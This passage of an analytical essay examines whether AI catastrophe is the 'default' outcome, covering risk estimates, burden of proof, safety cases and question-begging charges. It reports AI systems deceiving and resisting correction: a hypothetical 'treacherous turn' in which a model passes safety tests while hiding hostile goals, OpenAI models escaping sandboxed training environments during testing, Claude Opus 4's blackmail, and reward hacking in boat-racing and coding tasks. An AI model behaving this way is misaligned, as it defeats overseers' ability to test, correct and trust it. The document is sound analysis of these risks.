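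Gold's complaint about authority is harder to answer. A job title gives a guess more weight than its evidence deserves, and a headline can leave out its caveats. Hubinger did write "personally", but a reader who saw only "10%" could not know whether he had calculated it, or what he assumed governments and companies would do. If he stated the baseline, other people could work out whether they disagree with him, though the figure still wouldn't be scientific.

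### The estimates side by side

The table lists the estimates by date. Where a speaker stated no baseline, it is usually best to assume the estimate is a forecast, since people who say how likely something is normally allow for what others will do. The gaps between MIRI and Ord and between MIRI and the optimists of 2019 are too large for different baselines to explain. Many of the smaller differences could disappear if everyone answered the same question.

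| Source | Date | Figure | Time span | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah | 2019 | About 10%, extinction by AI working against people | None stated | No additional work by longtermists |
| Ord | 2020 | About 1 in 10, existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | This century | Forecast, including people's response |
| Ord | 2020 | About 1 in 6, all existential risks | This century | Forecast, including people's response |
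| Ord | 2020 | About 1 in 3, all existential risks | This century | Business as usual |
| Bensinger's survey, first question | 2021 | Median 20%, drastic loss of value | None stated | Expected effort, compared with a huge one |
| Bensinger's survey, second question | 2021 | Median 30%, drastic loss of value from misaligned AI | None stated | None stated |
| Other survey of the field | 2021 | Median 10%, existential catastrophe from AI | None stated | None stated |
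| AI Impacts' survey of researchers | 2023 | Median 5% or 10%, depending on wording, extinction or severe disempowerment | None stated | None stated |
| Hinton | April 2024 | Over 50%, "existential threat" | None stated | None stated |
| Hinton | By 2025 | 10%, AI wipes out humanity | 20 years | None stated |
| MIRI | 2025 | Over 90%, extinction | None stated | No aggressive near-term policy response |
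| Cappelen and colleagues | About 2025 | At least 5%, extinction, near-extinction or loss of autonomy | A few thousand years | Forecast, including a possible ban |
| Survey of summit attendees | February 2026 | Median 25%, extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | Before 2100 | None stated |
| Shlegeris | 2026 | About 35%, AI takeover | 10 years | None stated |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | Over 10%, extinction | 10 years | None stated |

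## How the claim shifts the burden of proof

People who can't agree on the probability of catastrophe often argue instead about who has the burden of proof, or the obligation to supply evidence. That burden falls on whoever departs from the accepted starting assumption. If catastrophe is the default outcome, it seems that developers should have to show that their systems are safe, whereas otherwise the people who are worried should have to show that the systems are dangerous. But people use "burden of proof" to mean at least three things: whose turn it is to answer in a debate, what probability to start from, and who must show that something is safe before it goes ahead.

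### Debates, starting probabilities and permits

The legal scholar John Wigmore gives the example of a man who finds a purse on a crowded pavement. A stranger claims it, and the man asks for proof. The stranger's first story is unconvincing, so the man keeps the purse, but he hands it over once the stranger describes exactly what is in it. If a second person then claimed the purse, she would have to explain how the stranger knew the contents. In *Burden of Proof in Deliberation Dialogs*, the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton (2010) calls this kind of burden local, because it can pass from one side to the other as arguments come in. A global burden stays on one side and decides who wins if the evidence is inconclusive. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has the global burden throughout, even when its evidence is so strong that the defence had better answer it.

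A starting probability is how likely someone thinks a claim is before looking at the evidence. A presumption is a view that stands until somebody gives a good enough reason to drop it. The two are easy to confuse, but Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century archbishop who wrote a textbook on rhetoric, distinguished them. He wrote that a presumption in favour of a view does not mean "a preponderance of probability in its favour" (quoted in Godden and Walton, 2007, *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation*). Courts, for example, presume that defendants are innocent. If 80% of defendants turned out to be guilty, a judge could expect the next one to be guilty but would still have to acquit her if the prosecution proved nothing.

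Medicines are the clearest example of a duty to show safety before acting. In the United States, a company that wants to sell a new drug must first show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective. Walton discusses a case in which the burden fell on the FDA instead. Contaminated heparin, an imported ingredient that prevents blood clots, had killed patients. A member of a congressional committee complained that the FDA had to show at the border that an imported ingredient was unsafe, and he wanted the importer to have to show that it was safe. His change would hold untested shipments at the border instead of letting them in, without changing how likely any shipment was to be contaminated.

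The FDA keeps a shipment out if the importer can't show that it is safe, but this doesn't show that the shipment is contaminated. Concluding that it is would be an argument from ignorance, which treats the lack of proof of a claim as proof that the claim is false. Walton's *Burden of Proof* examines how this fallacy is related to the burden of proof. Both sides of the AI debate can commit it, either by concluding that superintelligence would be deadly because nobody has proved it safe, or by concluding that it would be safe because nobody has proved it deadly.

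### Bostrom's null hypothesis

In statistics, researchers keep a null hypothesis, often the assumption that a treatment has no effect, until the data count strongly against it. In the preface to his 2014 book, Bostrom used the term for the view that nobody yet needs to take the risks of future AI seriously. He set out to overturn this presumption, and Brundage thought Bostrom had demolished it.

Brundage thought so even though he believed the book hadn't settled whether one AI project could suddenly leave the others behind. The economist Robin Hanson had objected that intelligence is a collection of many separate skills, so there is no single place to improve it. Katja Grace had found surprisingly little evidence of a strong link between spending on a technology and how fast it improves. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio thought AI might run into a wall of complexity that may limit human intelligence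 too. Someone could give these objections considerable weight and still think the subject deserved research, because the case for research requires only that the risk be too large to ignore.

Brundage also complained about newspaper articles that tried to debunk the worry by citing how limited AI was at the time. That would have answered someone who thought the danger was close, but Bostrom argued that the problem was hard enough to be worth starting on decades early.

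Rejecting the null hypothesis doesn't make catastrophe the presumption, just as showing that a drug has some effect doesn't show that it cures most patients. Most published estimates of the risk fall between "we can ignore this" and "this will happen unless somebody prevents it".

### Describing a route to disaster

If people presume that AI is safe, anyone who is worried has to describe a believable route to disaster. The scientist Michael Nielsen imagines such an exchange in *ASI existential risk* (2025), where "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence. A member of a doomsday cult asks a superintelligence to help start a deadly pandemic. A sceptic replies that developers will train their systems to refuse, and Nielsen answers that other people can remove that training cheaply. The sceptic then doubts that such a virus is possible, that the AI would help more than a web search, and that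 anybody wants to end the world, and Nielsen answers each doubt. The sceptic's last reply, which Nielsen considers the best, is that society will stop the attack in another way, such as controlling the equipment for making genetic material.

When safety is the presumption, Nielsen has to answer every objection, because one good one is enough to block the scenario. If catastrophe were the presumption, the facts about viruses, cults and barriers would be the same, but the sceptic would have to name a barrier and show that it would hold against every attempt like the one in the scenario.

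In September 2026, Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at UNSW in Sydney, looked for believable ways AI could cause human extinction. In CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?*, he lists five and offers some reassurance about most of them. He says, for example, that an AI trying to cover the planet with paperclip factories would need planning permission, and that protesters would block the bulldozers.

Arguing against catastrophe scenarios one at a time can leave a lot of risk. Suppose a reader still gives each of five independent routes to catastrophe a 2% chance. The chance that at least one of them happens is 1 − 0.98⁵, or almost 10%, and routes that nobody has thought of would add to it.

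Walsh complains that people who expect doom fall back on an "annoying catch-22". When asked how a superintelligence would kill everyone, they answer that only a superintelligence could know, and that we might as well ask the family dog to imagine thermonuclear war. The complaint is fair if they offer this answer as evidence, since they could give the same answer about a danger that didn't exist.

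People can sometimes predict a result without predicting the steps. Anyone who plays the chess engine Stockfish can expect to lose without knowing how. That prediction relies on a long record of games in which Stockfish played to win, and no such record exists for superintelligence. The comparison makes it reasonable to think that a superintelligence would find a way to defeat us if it tried, but gives no reason to think that it would try.

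### Passing the test

If people presume catastrophe instead, developers have to show that it won't happen, and the obvious way is to test the system first. But in Cotra's scenario, the AI system Alex passes all of its safety tests, and Bostrom warned in 2014 that a hostile system would behave well until people could no longer stop it. He called this change of behaviour a "treacherous turn".

His warning could make the burden impossible to meet. If safe and treacherous systems both behave well in tests, developers cannot tell them apart by running more tests. A treacherous system might even exist already and be hiding what it can do. A developer could fairly object that any product would fail such a standard.

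The problem is more serious the better a treacherous system can hide. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a system is treacherous, and that safe systems always pass. If each test had an independent 10% chance of exposing a treacherous system, 20 passes in a row would lower the probability of treachery to about 11%, and 50 would lower it to about 0.5%. But if half of all treacherous systems can pass every test, the probability never falls below one in three, however many tests the system passes.

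More tests of the same kind can't get below that floor, but other evidence can. Researchers can look inside a model for signs that it has detected a test, as Anthropic has begun to do. They can also study earlier models. Hiding a goal for a long time takes planning and self-control, so if training produces hostile goals, some models would probably have them before they were any good at hiding them. If developers examine every generation carefully and never find such a goal, that is some evidence that training doesn't produce them. The evidence is weaker if the goals and the skill at hiding them would appear together.

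A developer can also try to show that a system couldn't do serious harm even if it were treacherous. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) describes such an attempt. The company used its strongest models to attack the barriers around its training environment, and they found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. If a model really tries to break out and fails, that is better evidence of safety than good behaviour, which the model may be faking. But a treacherous model could find a weakness and not report it.

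### Rival presumptions

People who want to build a superintelligence and people who want to ban it can each use Whately's own examples to put the burden of proof on the other side. He thought there was a presumption against change, so anyone who proposes a change has to argue for it, and building a superintelligence would be an enormous change. He also thought that every restriction is an evil in itself, so the people who defend one have to show that it is necessary, and a ban would be a restriction. When two presumptions conflicted, he relied on common sense to decide which was stronger.

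The logician Alfred Sidgwick objected in 1884 that rules about presumptions need an authority behind them. A court can make a prosecutor lose for failing to prove her case. In an ordinary argument, Sidgwick wrote, laying the burden on an opponent amounts to asking for proof as a favour, and if the opponent declines, the only penalty is that the audience may remain unconvinced. Walton illustrates the problem with an imaginary exchange about car insurance in Rhode Island. One side demands proof that a new system would lower premiums, the other demands proof that it wouldn't, and soon they are just saying "No, it's not" and "Yes, it is". Arguments about AI on podcasts and websites can end the same way, because nobody there has a judge's authority.

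Sceptics can also appeal to history. Nielsen accepts that people have mostly allowed innovation and dealt with problems as they arose. He writes that for every case like asbestos or leaded petrol, there are thousands of inventions whose early problems existing institutions largely overcame. That is a good reason to start from a low probability of disaster. He expects this approach to keep working for a while with AI, so that people who worry about extinction will mostly seem wrong in the short term. But the approach depends on having time to respond, and he doubts that institutions could keep up if AI suddenly made it much easier to invent cheap and devastating weapons. If he is right, a few more years without a disaster will be only weak evidence against him.

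The precautionary principle reverses the usual presumption for some dangers. In Walton's rough version, if an action might cause severe or irreversible harm, and there is no conclusive evidence that it won't, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to go ahead. An early use was to stop ships from emptying their bilges into the sea, even though scientists did not yet have the data to assess the damage. Critics reply that nobody can prove with certainty that a new product is safe. Precautions can also do harm. For example, critics cite a cholera outbreak that resulted from fear of chlorinated water.

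Walton would set no special burden at the start, even when the public is in danger. Whoever alleges a serious and irreversible harm has to produce at least a little evidence for it. The other side then has to show that the action is safe, to a standard that depends on the harm's severity and likelihood and on the action's benefits.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

A simple decision rule combines the same considerations. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, which will otherwise happen with probability p. Without the precaution the expected loss is p × L, so the precaution is worth taking if C is less than that, or in other words if

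p > C / L.

If the precaution costs 1 and the loss would be 1,000, the threshold is 0.1%. Someone who puts the risk at 1% should then take the precaution, even though she is 99% sure that the catastrophe won't happen. She can support it without accepting that catastrophe is the default outcome or settling who has the burden of proof.

Few precautions work perfectly. If a precaution removes only a fraction r of the risk, the condition becomes p > C / (r × L). The table applies this condition to four measures with invented costs and fractions, again with a loss of 1,000.

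| Measure | Cost | Share of the risk it removes | Worth it if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| More safety research | 1 | 10% | 1% |
| Outside testing before release | 5 | 20% | 2.5% |
| A pause of a few years | 50 | 25% | 20% |
| A long worldwide ban | 300 | 50% | 60% |

With these numbers, a person who puts the risk at 10% should support research and testing and oppose both the pause and the ban. MIRI's figure of over 90% would justify all four. So the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome matters most for the expensive measures. Research and testing are justified without it. Someone who wants a worldwide ban needs either a high probability of catastrophe or a reason to think the table overstates the cost of the ban or understates the loss.

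The loss may well be greater. Someone who counts all the people who would never be born might put it at 100,000, which would lower the threshold for the ban to 0.6%. If the loss is large enough, the rule justifies almost any precaution against almost any danger, however poor the evidence. One safeguard is to ask whether the precaution could also cause a disaster. Suppose a ban had a 1% chance of causing an equally great loss, perhaps because less careful developers carried on in secret. To be worth it, the ban would have to lower the original risk by more than one percentage point, no matter how great the loss was.

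The p in the rule is a baseline, the risk if people skip this one precaution but do everything else they would have done anyway. An ordinary forecast may be too low because it may already include the precaution's effect. A figure for a world with no safety effort is usually too high because it leaves out all the other precautions too. In the worked example with hard and easy alignment, the risk was 50% with no effort and 15% with a serious effort in every future. The whole effort cut the risk by 35 percentage points, but a single measure within it might cut it by only one or two.

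### What developers now have to show

Some AI companies have accepted part of the burden of proof. Their early safety policies set conditions for halting work if a company's safeguards were not enough to manage the risks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The companies wrote these conditions themselves and could revise them.

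A safety case requires more of the developer, who must make a positive argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from other safety-critical industries, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied it to developing an AI system as well as releasing one. One company's plan, quoted in the 2025 comparison *All the lab's AI safety plans*, included "an affirmative case" that would identify the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels.

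OpenAI moved in this direction during 2026. In August, after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, it kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it gathered "more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It also expects staff to pause an activity if a monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power that the monitored work uses.

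In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, saying that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that nobody has dealt with before.

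On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. One of their two principles, reported in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The other would limit how much smarter than people a superintelligence may be, though the limit could rise over time. They think that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding, so proving that a system is aligned would not be enough.

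The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, as A News reported in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI suggests deciding when a model has reached a threshold by using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, along with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code.

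If every company had to meet the same standards, a careful one could lose less ground to its rivals. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and it cited the competitive disadvantage of that decision as a reason for common standards. Under such standards, C in the decision rule would be smaller for each company, so precautions would be worth taking at a lower level of risk.

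The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. Some laws already apply. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework on how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. The California law mainly requires developers to disclose how they manage serious risks, and they don't need a licence to train a model. A drug company has to convince a regulator before it can sell its product, whereas OpenAI itself decided to pause its training in September.

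## Whether the claim begs the question

An argument begs the question when it relies on a premise that nobody would accept without already accepting the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* describes two versions. In one, the premise and the conclusion are the same statement in different words. Whately's example was the argument that free speech is good for the state because it is in the community's interest that everyone can speak freely. In the other, the premise treats an open question as settled. Suppose people agree that murder is wrong but disagree about whether capital punishment is murder. Someone who argues that capital punishment is wrong because it is murder assumes the disputed point.

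Both arguments are valid. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and every statement follows from itself. *Question-Begging Arguments* (2019) gives the example "Plato is dead, therefore Plato is dead", which is valid and has a true premise but would not persuade anyone who doubted that Plato is dead. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is why valid reasoning can still be fallacious.

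The premises of any valid argument already contain its conclusion in some sense, so begging the question has to be a narrower fault. Edwards (1998) suggests in *Pathological Circularity* that all good arguments are weakly circular. On his account, an argument begs the question when it relies on an assumption that its audience can't accept without further argument, so the same argument can beg the question for one audience and not for another. A speaker at a MIRI staff meeting could probably assume that developers don't know how to choose a superintelligence's goals, but she would be begging the question if she assumed this at a conference of AI optimists.

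### Catastrophe by definition

The default claim would be empty if it followed from the meanings of its words, as in this argument:

1. The default outcome of superintelligence is what happens without alignment.
2. Alignment is whatever prevents superintelligence from causing a catastrophe.
3. Therefore, the default outcome of superintelligence is a catastrophe.

By the same reasoning, drowning is the default outcome of taking a bath, because a bather will drown unless something prevents it. This is true of every bath and is no reason to avoid one. The probability of any catastrophe, given that nothing prevents it, is 1, however unlikely the catastrophe is. It is more useful to ask how often something does prevent it.

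No published critic seems to make exactly this charge. The closest objection is in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all valuable work. They argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligences and none that people can test on earlier systems.

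But a claim that nobody can test yet can still be false, unlike a claim that is true by definition. Nobody can check whether there is a gold coin at the bottom of a particular ocean trench, but there probably isn't one. If people build a superintelligence with today's methods and everyone survives, Yudkowsky and Soares will have been wrong. That outcome would not refute the numbered argument, because its defender could say that something must have prevented the catastrophe.

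The charge also depends on an odd definition of alignment, under which misalignment is catastrophic by definition. If alignment just means doing what developers or users intend, a misaligned system might do little harm, and a dictator might use an aligned one to do a great deal. The claim that misalignment leads to catastrophe therefore needs evidence.

People can still slip into the odd definition when they defend the claim. Suppose developers try to build a superintelligence that cures diseases, but the one they build cares only about number theory and leaves everyone alone. It is misaligned, so it counts against the view that misalignment is fatal. Replying that it must have been aligned because it did no harm would save the claim only by changing the meaning of "aligned".

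Omohundro's phrase "unless explicitly counteracted" carries a similar risk, because any tendency is present unless something successfully counteracts it. But the word "explicitly" gives his claim some content, because it refers to deliberate effort. He would be wrong if an advanced system never developed the drives even though nobody had tried to prevent them.

### Assuming that developers fail

Critics more often object to a hidden premise about developers. Written out in full, the argument they have in mind is:

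1. A superintelligence whose goals nobody had managed to choose would probably cause a catastrophe.
2. Nobody will manage to choose the goals of the first superintelligence.
3. Therefore, the first superintelligence will probably cause a catastrophe.

Orthogonality and instrumental convergence support premise 1 but not premise 2, though the phrase "by default" can make them seem to support both.

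Agar comes close to making this charge when he says that Bostrom "conflates" a conditional claim about a hostile superintelligence with a forecast that one will appear. He doesn't call this begging the question, and strictly speaking it is a confusion between two claims. But inferring the forecast from the conditional would require something like premise 2, which Agar rejects.

Agar rejects it because he expects AI systems to learn to act in the world gradually. The first ones will be "clumsy agents", which may know a great deal but are bad at acting on it. If a floor-cleaning robot started ramming people, its engineers would notice and correct it. A system for studying cancer might form the goal of giving people the disease, but it would reveal this if it suddenly started recommending tobacco and sunbeds. Agar compares the engineers to parents who correct a child's behaviour as the child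 grows more independent. He also expects there to be many AI systems, which could restrain one that went wrong. He contrasts this with bringing back a live Tyrannosaurus by time travel. No existing technology is leading towards that, so it would be odd to start building cages.

Agar's argument is partly outdated, because he expected programmers to "rewrite any offending lines of code", and nobody can do that with a neural network's goals. He may still be right that people will have many chances to correct weak systems before they have to deal with strong ones.

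*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, is the only critique that explicitly uses the phrase "begging the question." Discussing Omohundro's chess example, the post argues that a chess program searches only through the moves its designers have defined, and that its goal has no meaning outside them. More computing power would let it search further ahead, but it could never choose to break into another computer, because that isn't a chess move. The post then imagines someone asking about a program whose options do go beyond chess, and answers, "Well, that is begging the question." Such a program might find harmful tactics, and we shouldn't be surprised if a military drone that could identify and kill people killed its opponent after we taught it chess.

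This is a good objection to the idea that an ordinary chess program would become dangerous just by getting better at chess. But the writer accepts that a system with enough options could find the harmful tactics, which is most of what Omohundro needs for his argument. Developers do build systems with such options. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, mentions Auto-GPT, an assistant that connected ChatGPT to the internet. Barnett and colleagues, who reject the default claim, also point out that people often give AI systems new tools. A defender of Omohundro can therefore point to real systems with many options instead of assuming that they exist.

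Bales and colleagues expect the goals of future AI systems to be constrained by people's intentions, the training material and the limits of the technology, "rather than entirely arbitrary". Orthogonality and instrumental convergence are claims about goals in general, so both could be true and still be irrelevant to the goals that AI systems actually get. If there are strong reasons to expect arbitrary goals anyway, they add, those reasons "deserve to be stated more clearly than they have been". They are in effect asking for an argument for premise 2. The same criticism applies to Gallow, who gave his superintelligence random desires and reached a more reassuring conclusion.

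*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, accuses people who worry about AI of a "switcheroo", in which they defend orthogonality as a claim about what is possible and then treat hostile AI as likely. The post calls the claim about possibility the "motte", after the fortified mound where a castle's defenders retreat when they can't hold the land around it.

Yudkowsky has asserted premise 2 outright. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus 2025) quotes a post from April 2022, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, in which he wrote, "It's obvious at this point that humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem". If he used this opinion as a premise, he would beg the question against everyone who doesn't find it obvious.

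### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accuse the argument of a different fault, equivocation. In their reconstruction, the first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They think both are true when read charitably, but only if "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. A standard example of equivocation is "The end of life is death, and happiness is the end of life, so death is happiness", where "end" changes its meaning in the same way.

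Müller and Cannon think the first premise needs general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, while the second needs only instrumental intelligence, or skill at achieving a given goal. In their example, a foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, while a general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. An AI would need the general's kind of intelligence to escape human control, but then it could also reflect on its goals and change them. Müller and Cannon imagine a program that can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They see no reason why a system capable of the first thought would be incapable of the second.

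One answer is that the program could have the second thought without changing its goal. It might predict exactly what a moral philosopher would say about Go and still aim only to win. Müller and Cannon reply that this is an extra premise, which would need its own defence. Bales and colleagues argue that people, who have general intelligence, have often threatened large parts of humanity without examining their goals and becoming better. If general intelligence can coexist with dangerous goals in humans, it could presumably do so in AI.

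An argument that begs the question can be valid, unlike one that equivocates. But someone who repairs the equivocation may end up begging the question, for example by adding the premise that a superintelligence wouldn't change its goals in our favour, however much it reflected on them. The argument would then be valid, but Müller and Cannon would have no reason to accept it until the new premise was defended. They make this complaint about one possible repair, the view that no goal is better than any other. They would expect anyone who relied on that view to state and justify it, "but neither of these has happened".

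The conclusion determines how strong the new premise must be. Müller and Cannon's version concludes only that superintelligence poses an existential risk, so it needs only the premise that a superintelligence might keep a dangerous goal. Concluding that catastrophe is the most likely outcome requires showing that a superintelligence would probably keep such a goal.

### "Default" as a loaded word

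A third way to beg the question is to describe a disputed forecast as if it were a neutral starting point:

1. People should expect the default outcome unless someone gives them a good reason not to.
2. Catastrophe is the default outcome of superintelligence.
3. Therefore, people should expect catastrophe unless someone gives them a good reason not to.

Premise 1 is reasonable if "default" means a presumption. But the evidence for premise 2 may show only that catastrophe would follow if nobody chose the system's goals. In that case, the two premises use "default" in different senses, and the argument is invalid. If "default" means a presumption in both premises, the argument is valid, but premise 2 is what the other side disputes.

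Lander University's *Introduction to Logic* calls words that assume the point in dispute "question-begging epithets". A prosecutor uses one if she refers to the defendant as "the murderer" in her opening speech. "Default" is harder to notice than "murderer" because it sounds technical and expresses no disapproval.

No published critic seems to object explicitly to the word "default" on this ground. Svarc comes closest, in a footnote in *Defending Alignment*, a commentary on Cappelen and colleagues' survival stories. Cappelen and colleagues had written that training AI with human feedback doesn't seem a scalable way to prevent humanity's long-term destruction. Svarc writes that they "appear to assume" there is a "default path" to destruction, which the training has to block. "Default path" is Svarc's phrase, so Svarc is objecting to their assumption, not their wording.

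Svarc mainly argues that conflict doesn't have to end in destruction. Nation-states also pursue long-term goals, favour some people over others and come into conflict. Someone who thinks nation-states will destroy humanity should still explain how, perhaps by discussing nuclear weapons and the psychology of the people who control them. Instrumental convergence doesn't provide that explanation for AI, because wanting some power is different from wanting as much as possible. A father needs some resources to look after his children, but it isn't always in his interest to acquire more. In Svarc's view, the argument needs the much stronger claim that, for a wide range of plausible goals, an AI system's best chance of getting what it wants is to seek power even if this destroys humanity. People who just call destruction the default can leave that claim unstated and undefended.

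### Conditions that people can check

A defender can answer the charge about definitions by naming a condition that people can check without knowing what happened afterwards. For example, she could say that a superintelligence would probably kill everyone if companies built it with training methods like today's. The condition is not defined in terms of catastrophe, so the claim could be false.

The claim as a whole is harder to test, since nobody can safely build a superintelligence to see what it does. Barnett and colleagues think the evidence from existing systems is against it. Millions of people use AI every day, in many situations that weren't in the training data, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers train chatbots to seem friendly, and many different goals could produce that friendliness, so it is weak evidence about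 the chatbots' goals.

Barnett and colleagues object that one could say the same about anybody. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, and perhaps "most possible goals related to sharing cookies are not generous at all", but nobody should believe in a plot without specific evidence of one. This is a good reply to anyone who relies on counting possible motives. But we trust the coworker partly because we know people often share food and hardly ever poison it. We have no such record for superintelligences, so we can't be nearly as confident about them.

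Yudkowsky and Soares also list six kinds of bad behaviour as evidence that AI systems have "alien drives". The six include Claude Opus 4's blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cheating on programming tasks, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that people do all these things too, so the examples fit a theory of "human drives" better. The two sides disagree about what the evidence shows, and evidence would be irrelevant if the claim were true by definition.

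### Support that doesn't assume catastrophe

The premise that developers will fail to choose a system's goals also has support that doesn't assume catastrophe. Bales and colleagues describe two ways in which training can go wrong. In a boat-racing game, one system learned to steer in circles collecting points instead of winning the race, because its designers had rewarded the wrong thing. Another system learned to collect apples and avoid monsters. It picked up shields for protection, and kept collecting them in places with no monsters, where they were useless. Its reward was fine, but its behaviour didn't suit the new situation. Someone can accept both results and still expect superintelligence to be safe, so a defender who cites them isn't begging the question.

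These examples may still be weak evidence. The one with the shields comes from a paper by Shah and others on this kind of failure, and Svarc examines the paper's five examples. One has a known solution, and the researchers weren't sure that another was a genuine case. In a third, a language model doing algebra asked the user a question when it already had all the information it needed. The researchers designed many of the examples to go wrong, so they warned that the examples show little about how often such failures happen in practice. Cappelen and colleagues also cite a list of alignment failures compiled by DeepMind, but half of its entries are older than the training method that Cappelen and colleagues criticize.

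Svarc's objections show that the evidence for premise 2 is thin. A defender could answer them with better examples from stronger models, which Svarc thinks may exist, whereas better examples would not help an argument that assumed its own conclusion.

### The same charges against "safe by default"

Optimists can beg the question too. Agar writes, "The same technological trends that generate the problem solve it." If "trends" covers whatever work makes AI safe, the claim is true by definition. If it covers only the usual work of making AI more useful, he has to show that this work will also make AI safe. His argument about clumsy agents is meant to show that, but it assumes that weak systems will reveal their bad goals, which people who worry about deceptive AI dispute.

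Barnett and colleagues describe repeated testing and repair as the "normal process of making technologies safe". Like "default", "normal" can make the burden of proof seem to fall on anyone who doubts that the process will work for superintelligence. But they also give reasons. They compare future AI systems to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but can't easily take over the world. They argue that if AI systems spend long enough at that level of power, people can find and correct their faults. They add that language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

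This is independent support, but like the boat race example, it relies on extrapolating from weak systems to much stronger ones. A critic who dismisses the boat race for that reason should be just as cautious about the evidence from GPT-5.

### A careful version and a careless one

Cotra's 2022 argument is a careful version of the default claim. She calls an AI takeover more likely than not, but only under three stated conditions about racing, training and precautions.

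Her claim isn't true by definition, because all three conditions could hold without a takeover. She argues from the mistakes that human evaluators make, which a sceptic can check, rather than assuming that the model's goals are random. The charge that she assumes failure is strongest near the end of her argument, where it matters whether early training might have made the model reliably helpful. She discusses that possibility and gives reasons for not relying on it, so her premise may be doubtful but it doesn't beg the question. The charge of loaded wording also fails, because she doesn't present the conditions about racing and precautions as forecasts. That charge could succeed against someone who quoted her conclusion without the conditions.

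A careless version of the claim might be "Catastrophe is the default outcome of superintelligence, because its preferences won't match ours no matter how anyone trains it." The second half is close to a line that Barnett and colleagues quote from Yudkowsky and Soares's book: a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained".

Even this version isn't true by definition, since a superintelligence could have different preferences from ours and do no harm. But it does assume failure. Optimists think the right training would give a system acceptable goals, and "no matter how anyone trains it" rules this out without giving them a reason. That criticism is less fair to the book, which argues by analogy with evolution and elsewhere limits its claim to anything like current techniques.

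The charge of loaded wording is also correct. The sentence has no stated baseline, so a listener can't tell whether it is a forecast or a claim about what would happen without further effort. Replacing "no matter how anyone trains it" with "if developers train it with today's methods" would supply a baseline and leave open whether better training could work. The speaker would still need evidence that today's methods fail.

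## The climate dispute over "business as usual"

Climate researchers have long argued about a baseline scenario called RCP8.5, which describes a century with no climate policy and very high emissions. Scientists and journalists often called it "business as usual", which suggested that the world was heading for those emissions unless governments acted. Critics objected that such high emissions were unlikely even if governments did nothing.

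### What RCP8.5 assumed

An emissions scenario describes how much greenhouse gas people might release over the coming decades, given assumptions about population, income, technology and policy. Climate modellers use it to simulate how much the planet would warm. Their results are easier to compare if they use the same scenarios, so in 2011 researchers published a shared set of four, called representative concentration pathways (RCPs).

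The number in each name is the scenario's radiative forcing in 2100, in watts per square metre. Radiative forcing is the extra heating that the Earth gets from greenhouse gases and other human influences, compared with pre-industrial times. *The representative concentration pathways* (van Vuuren, Edmonds and colleagues, 2011) explains that researchers reviewed 324 published scenarios and chose four levels, 2.6, 4.5, 6 and 8.5, to cover the range. They wanted an even number of levels so that the set would have no obvious middle.

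RCP8.5 was near the 90th percentile of the baseline scenarios, which assume no climate policy. Most of these scenarios had emissions in 2100 close to RCP6's. Published scenarios are not a random sample of possible futures, so the percentile doesn't mean that a world without climate policy had a 10% chance of exceeding RCP8.5. Treating them as a random sample would be another counting argument. Van Vuuren's team attached no likelihood to any of the four pathways and warned readers not to interpret them as forecasts.

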